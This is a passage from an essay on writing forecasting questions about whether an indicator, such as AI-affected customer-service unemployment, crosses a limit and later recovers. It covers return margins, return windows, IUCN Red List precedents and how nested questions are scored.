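Metaculus already has questions about recovery, though they concern the human population rather than AI. *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) asks how many years would pass before the population was above 1 billion again. *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) sets the limit at 400 million people and counts the 20 years from the crossing. *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* applies only if the population has fallen below 400 million by 2100 and people have not died out within 20 years. Together, these questions include a return level that differs from the limit, a window that starts at the crossing, and a forecast of recovery that depends on a crossing.

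The closest idea in writing about AI comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a failure to recover by an arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. They would report only that society had not recovered by that date. The template's label for the worst outcome, "crossed and not returned", is limited in the same way. It means that the indicator made no sustained return within the window, so it also covers episodes that end after it closes.

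### The template

The example again uses unemployment among customer-service workers, with invented figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Quarterly unemployment rate of customer-service workers, from the national statistics office |
| Limit | 8%; a rate above this exceeds it |
| Crossing deadline | The exceedance must begin by December 31, 2030 |
| Minimum time above | Two consecutive quarters |
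| Return margin | 0.5 percentage points, so the rate must fall to 7.5% or lower |
| Minimum time below | Four consecutive quarters at 7.5% or lower |
| Return window | Those four quarters must begin within 20 quarters of the crossing |
| Re-crossing | A shorter dip doesn't end the episode; a new exceedance after a sustained return is a separate episode |
| Revised data | The first published figure counts, unless the office corrects an error before the question resolves |
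| Discontinued series | Use a substitute named in advance; if there is none, keep any confirmed crossing and annul the question about the return |
| Last possible resolution | December 31, 2036 |

The indicator should measure what people hope will recover, such as a skill, rather than the pressure that damaged it, such as AI use. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its model, people's ability to adapt can settle at a high level or decline to zero. If a period of heavy AI use pushes this ability below a critical point, it keeps declining even after people stop using AI, and recovery requires deliberate retraining or some other change in conditions. Nobody has shown that real skills behave this way, but if they do, a question about AI use would record a reversal while the skill was still declining.

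The template also leaves out the cause, so its title shouldn't mention job losses from AI. A writer who wants to include the cause could compare exposed jobs with similar ones, but would also have to track the number of exposed jobs, as with the employment gap among young workers.

The *return margin* stops small movements around 8% from ending and restarting the episode. It should exceed the indicator's usual random variation, which can be large for a single occupation because the survey includes few of its workers. But if the rate settles at 7.8% for years, the template records "crossed and not returned" even though the rate is below the original limit. The question's title should therefore ask whether the rate will return to 7.5%.

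### How long a recovery has to last

Conservation biologists face the same problem when a threatened species starts to recover. The Red List, a register of extinction risk kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), sorts species into categories such as Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Under the IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025), assessors may move a species to a lower threat category only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years, but they should move a species to a higher category without delay.

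The five years begin in the year when, according to the data, the species stopped meeting the criteria, even if nobody reassessed it until later. If assessors can't identify that year, they count from the current assessment. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses wildlife in Canada, uses the same waiting period in its *Table 6. Guidelines on transferring between status categories during a reassessment*. SPNL's *Why is it controversial to declare a species less threatened?* describes such a wait as a safety net against knee-jerk changes and mentions that scientists waited five years before reclassifying the Azores bullfinch.

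The template follows the IUCN in requiring more evidence for a recovery than for a decline, because announcing a recovery too early can do more harm than announcing it late. The IUCN's five-year wait would be too long for a quarterly unemployment rate, so the template uses four quarters, which cover every season and prevent one good summer from counting as a recovery. The IUCN has no waiting period for a decline, but the template requires two quarters above the limit because one high reading from a small survey may be an error.

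The Red List also has a useful way of handling category changes that come from better data. In one of the IUCN's examples, assessors list a species as Endangered because they think only 150 individuals are left. A later estimate of 400 moves it to the lower-risk category of Vulnerable. But 200 of those animals belong to a stable, previously unknown group, and the known group has grown only from 150 to 200. The assessors must record "new information" as the reason for the change because the real growth wasn't enough to move the species out of Endangered.

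The same thing could happen with unemployment. Suppose the statistics office discovers that it had missed many customer-service workers who work from home, and correcting the error lowers the rate from 9% to 7%. Nobody has found a job, so this shouldn't count as a return. The resolution criteria should specify that if the method changes, whoever resolves the question will compare the old and new figures for the quarters that have both, and adjust the new figures by the difference.

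If the series ends, Metaculus will normally look for an equivalent source, unless the question rules that out. Using the last available figure would be simpler, but it could resolve the question badly wrong. For example, if the series ended in 2031 with the rate at 9%, the question would resolve as "not returned" with several years of the window left. The discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, uses a similar rule as an example of how removing an ambiguity can make a question worse.

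### Formal definitions

Let *x(t)* be the indicator in quarter *t*, *L* the limit and *m* the return margin. Let *a* and *b* be the minimum numbers of quarters above and below, *D* the crossing deadline, and *W* the return window in quarters. The template then defines its results as follows:

- The *first crossing time*, *C*, is the first quarter on or before *D* that begins a run of at least *a* quarters with *x(t) > L*. If there is no such quarter, the outcome is "not crossed".
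- The *first sustained return time*, *R*, is the first quarter after *C* that begins a run of at least *b* quarters with *x(t) ≤ L − m*.
- The outcome is "overshoot" if *R ≤ C + W*, and "crossed and not returned" otherwise.
- The *peak excess*, or magnitude, is the largest value of *x(t) − L* from *C* until just before *R*.
- The *duration* is *R − C*.
- The *accumulated excess* is the sum of *x(t) − L* over the quarters from *C* until just before *R* in which the indicator is above the limit.

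If the indicator doesn't return within the window, observers calculate the peak and accumulated excess up to the window's end and record the duration as "more than *W*".

The table applies these definitions to an invented series.

| Quarter | Rate | What happens under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 Q2 | 8.2% | One quarter above 8%, too short to count |
| 2029 Q3 | 7.9% | Not crossed |
| 2029 Q4 | 8.6% | First crossing time |
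| 2030 Q1 | 9.4% | Crossing confirmed |
| 2030 Q2 | 10.1% | Peak |
| 2030 Q3 | 9.0% | Still above |
| 2030 Q4 | 7.8% | Below 8% but not down to 7.5% |
| 2031 Q1 | 8.3% | Above again, same episode |
| 2031 Q2 | 7.4% | First sustained return time |
| 2031 Q3 | 7.2% | Return not yet confirmed |
| 2031 Q4 | 7.3% | Return not yet confirmed |
| 2032 Q1 | 7.0% | Return confirmed |

The peak excess is 2.1 percentage points and the duration is six quarters. The accumulated excess is 0.6 + 1.4 + 2.1 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 5.4 point-quarters. Without a margin or minimum times, the same series would give three crossings and three returns in two years.

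Observers date the return to 2031 Q2, but they can't confirm it until they have the figure for 2032 Q1. Until then, the status is still "exceeded, outcome open".

### Why the return window starts at the crossing

A question could instead give every episode the same final date, such as the end of 2035. That is easier to explain, but it gives late crossings less time to reverse. The table compares two episodes that each last six years.

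| Episode | Must return by end of 2035 | Must return within five years | Must return within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in early 2027, returns in early 2033 | Overshoot | Not returned | Overshoot |
| Crosses in late 2030, returns in late 2036 | Not returned | Not returned | Overshoot |

The fixed date puts identical episodes in different categories, while a window counted from the crossing, whether five years or seven, puts them in the same one. The window also makes forecasts easier to interpret. With a fixed date, a forecaster who comes to expect a later crossing has to lower her probability of a return by then, even if she hasn't changed her mind about how quickly workers find jobs.

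Asking only for the state on the final date can also hide a reversal. If unemployment returned to normal in 2031 and an unrelated recession pushed it back above 8% in late 2035, the answer would be "above", the same as if the first episode had never ended.

Nobody knows in advance when a moving window will close. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks for absolute dates, because people reading a question ten years later may not know what a relative date refers to. The writer can satisfy this by adding the last date on which the window could close. In the example, if the crossing happens in the last quarter of 2030, the return has until the last quarter of 2035 to begin. Confirming it would take another three quarters, so the answer should be known by the end of 2036.

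A fixed date is still better when the decision depends on one. A government planning its unemployment budget for 2036 needs to know how many people will be out of work that year, however long they have been unemployed.

### One forecast, scored in two ways

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the rate will cross 8% by the end of 2030. If it does, she sees a 60% chance that it will still be above the limit at the end of 2035. This example uses a fixed date to keep the wording short, but the arithmetic is the same for a moving window. Her probabilities for the three outcomes are:

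- not crossed: 1 − 0.30 = 70%
- overshoot: 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%
- crossed and not returned: 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

She could enter these as one forecast with three outcomes or as answers to two yes-or-no questions. She would give 30% to "Will the rate cross 8%?" and 18% to "Will it cross 8% and still be above it at the end of 2035?" These questions are *nested*, because a yes to the second implies a yes to the first.

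The *Brier score* of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, the score is *proper*, meaning forecasters do best on average by giving the probabilities they believe.

| What happens | Score on "crossed" | Score on "crossed and still above" | Sum |
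|---|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.18² = 0.0324 | 0.1224 |
| Overshoot | 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.18² = 0.0324 | 0.5224 |
| Crossed and not returned | 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.82² = 0.6724 | 1.1624 |

The matching score for one question with three ordered outcomes is the *ranked probability score*. *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"* (Tippett, 2008) defines it as the sum of the squared differences between the running totals for the forecast and those for what happened.

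With the outcomes in the order above, the forecaster's running totals are 0.70, 0.82 and 1. If overshoot occurs, the running totals for the actual outcome are 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences are 0.49, 0.0324 and 0, which again sum to 0.5224. Some people normalise this score by dividing it by the number of outcomes minus one, which would give 0.2612 here and wouldn't change how forecasters rank.

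The ranked score always equals the sum of the two Brier scores. If *p* is the probability of crossing and *q* is the probability of crossing and still being above, the first two running totals are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, and the last is always 1. Subtracting both a forecast and its result from 1 leaves the squared difference between them unchanged. The three probabilities are 1 − *p*, *p* − *q* and *q*, so the nested questions carry the same information as the three-outcome question.

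The two questions also distinguish forecasters who would score the same on "ever crossed" alone. Suppose a colleague also gives a 30% chance of crossing but a 90% chance that, if it happens, the jobs won't come back, so his probability for "crossed and still above" is 27%. If overshoot occurs, both score 0.49 on the crossing question, but he scores 0.0729 on the other and she scores 0.0324.

This equality wouldn't hold with the ordinary Brier score for several outcomes, which ignores their order. If unemployment crossed the limit and didn't return, someone certain of an overshoot would do as badly under the ordinary score as someone certain that nothing would happen. The ranked score gives them 1 and 2 respectively, which is fairer because the person who predicted an overshoot was right about the crossing.

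### Four ways to ask

| Design | What the forecaster enters | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-outcome question | 70%, 12% and 18% | The probabilities must add up to 100% | A crossing doesn't settle the question |
| Two nested yes-or-no questions | 30% and 18% | The question about crossing can resolve early | The answers may contradict each other |
| A question about crossing and a conditional question about the return | 30%, then 40% for a return if the rate crosses | It asks about recovery directly | Most forecasts of a return may never get a score |
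| Numerical questions about peak and duration | A range of values with probabilities | They show how severe and long the episode was | They are harder to answer |

A three-outcome question is the clearest for readers, who can see the probability of an overshoot without subtracting. But if the statistics office stopped publishing after a crossing, nobody could choose between the two remaining outcomes, and the platform would probably have to cancel the whole question. With nested questions, the platform could still score the forecasts about the crossing.

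Nested questions need a check for contradictions. A forecaster who enters 20% for "crossed" and 25% for "crossed and still above" has implied a probability of minus 5% for overshoot. Metaculus treats the questions in a group as independent and doesn't require their probabilities to be consistent. Even if every forecaster is consistent, the combined forecasts can contradict each other when different people answer each question.

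In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely a return is if the limit is crossed. Metaculus can link two yes-or-no questions this way, and it annuls the conditional forecast if the condition isn't met. With a 30% chance of crossing, seven out of ten forecasts about recovery would go unscored. But people may think about recovery more carefully when they forecast it directly than when they have to combine it with the odds of a crossing.

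Conditional questions also fit well with the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If overshoot occurs, the forecaster scores −ln 0.30 on the crossing and −ln 0.40 on the return, for a total of about 2.12, the same as the −ln 0.12 from a three-outcome question. If the limit is never crossed, both designs give −ln 0.70. Which pair of yes-or-no questions is equivalent to the three-outcome question therefore depends on the score used.

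Numerical questions give readers the most information about harm. Unemployment can overshoot a limit by peaking at 8.5% or at 20%, and only a forecast of the peak distinguishes the two. A question about the peak also avoids the choice of a single limit. scoringrules describes the usual score for numerical forecasts as the sum of the Brier scores for every possible limit. But separate forecasts of peak and duration don't show whether the forecaster expects higher peaks to last longer, and neither question has an obvious answer if the limit is never crossed.

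For most AI questions, two nested questions and a numerical question about the peak would work best. Existing platforms can host them, and the page can show the probability of an overshoot by subtraction. The question about the crossing should close when the figure that confirms it appears. Backdating the close to the first high quarter would discard some forecasts, but only if a crossing occurred. Metaculus doesn't allow backdating if the timing affects the answer, because forecasters would no longer do best by giving their honest probabilities.

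### Objections to a recovery outcome

Calling an outcome "crossed and returned" might lead officials to treat it as the likely ending and do less to bring it about. The Red List shows that labels can influence support. According to Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have*, many grant programmes give priority to species in the threatened categories, so a recovering species can lose its funding while it still needs help.

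Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) reports that assessors moved the woylie, a small Australian marsupial, from Endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90%, and they listed it as Critically Endangered in 2008. It improved again after conservationists intervened, and reached Near Threatened in 2024.

A minimum time below the limit reduces this danger but can't remove it, because an indicator may stay low only while the support continues. Governments and funders should therefore not end support automatically when a question resolves as "overshoot". The forecast may also discourage complacency, because readers who see a 12% chance of an overshoot next to an 18% chance of no return can tell that recovery is the less likely result of a crossing.

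These questions can take years to resolve. Someone who forecasts in 2027 may have to wait until 2036 to learn whether the rate returned in time, and may have lost interest by then. But observers can confirm a crossing after two quarters and score the forecast of it at once. Only the forecast of the return has to wait, since no change in wording would let them learn sooner whether an indicator will recover. For indicators that change quickly, writers can choose a shorter window, as long as it leaves a realistic chance of recovery.

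A third outcome also leaves less data for each result. If someone asks about ten occupations and three cross the limit, perhaps one will return and two won't. Three cases are too few to judge a forecaster's skill at predicting recovery. Asking about more occupations helps less than it seems to, because a recession could affect many of them together. Nested questions still keep all ten cases for judging forecasts of a crossing. If researchers have too few cases, they can later combine "overshoot" with "not returned". If they recorded only "crossed", they would need the original data to separate the two, and it might no longer exist.

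The most practical objection is that extra rules give people more to dispute, including results near the new borderline that the return margin creates at 7.5% and the choice of substitute data. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that the site normally rejects questions that its staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

Vague wording only postpones these arguments until people know which answer would improve their scores. The same guidelines recommend Philip Tetlock's *clairvoyance test*, which asks whether someone who could see the future could say for certain how the question resolves. "Will customer-service employment recover from AI?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask what "recover" means. The template passes the test for any complete series of figures. A writer can also put the rules into a short computer program and run it on old data,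 such as the US unemployment figures for 2020. That makes resolution quick and reveals gaps in the rules before anyone has made a forecast.

### When "ever crossed" is enough

Some questions don't need a recovery outcome. If a law gives workers extra unemployment benefits as soon as the unemployment rate has been above 8% for two quarters, the finance ministry needs to know whether the rate will stay above 8% for that long. A later fall below 8% might affect the total cost, but it can't undo the decision to start paying. A company might also agree to stop using an AI system if human reviewers check less than half of the system's work in any month. Its managers would want to know the chance of that happening even once.

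The same is true when the crossing does irreversible harm. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction from AI as the human population falling below 5,000 *at any time* before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. If the population fell to 4,000 and later grew again, the regrowth would matter enormously to the survivors, but billions would still have died. A question about recovery could be useful for planning shelters or food stores, but recovery shouldn't change the answer to the question about the catastrophe.

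In less clear cases, a writer can ask whether knowing about a return would change anyone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. The same method could test a recovery outcome. If a forecaster would put some long-term risk at 6% after a crossing, whether or not the indicator returned, the extra outcome would not help her assess that risk. If she would put it at 3% after a return and 9% without one, a question that records only the crossing would leave out information she needs.
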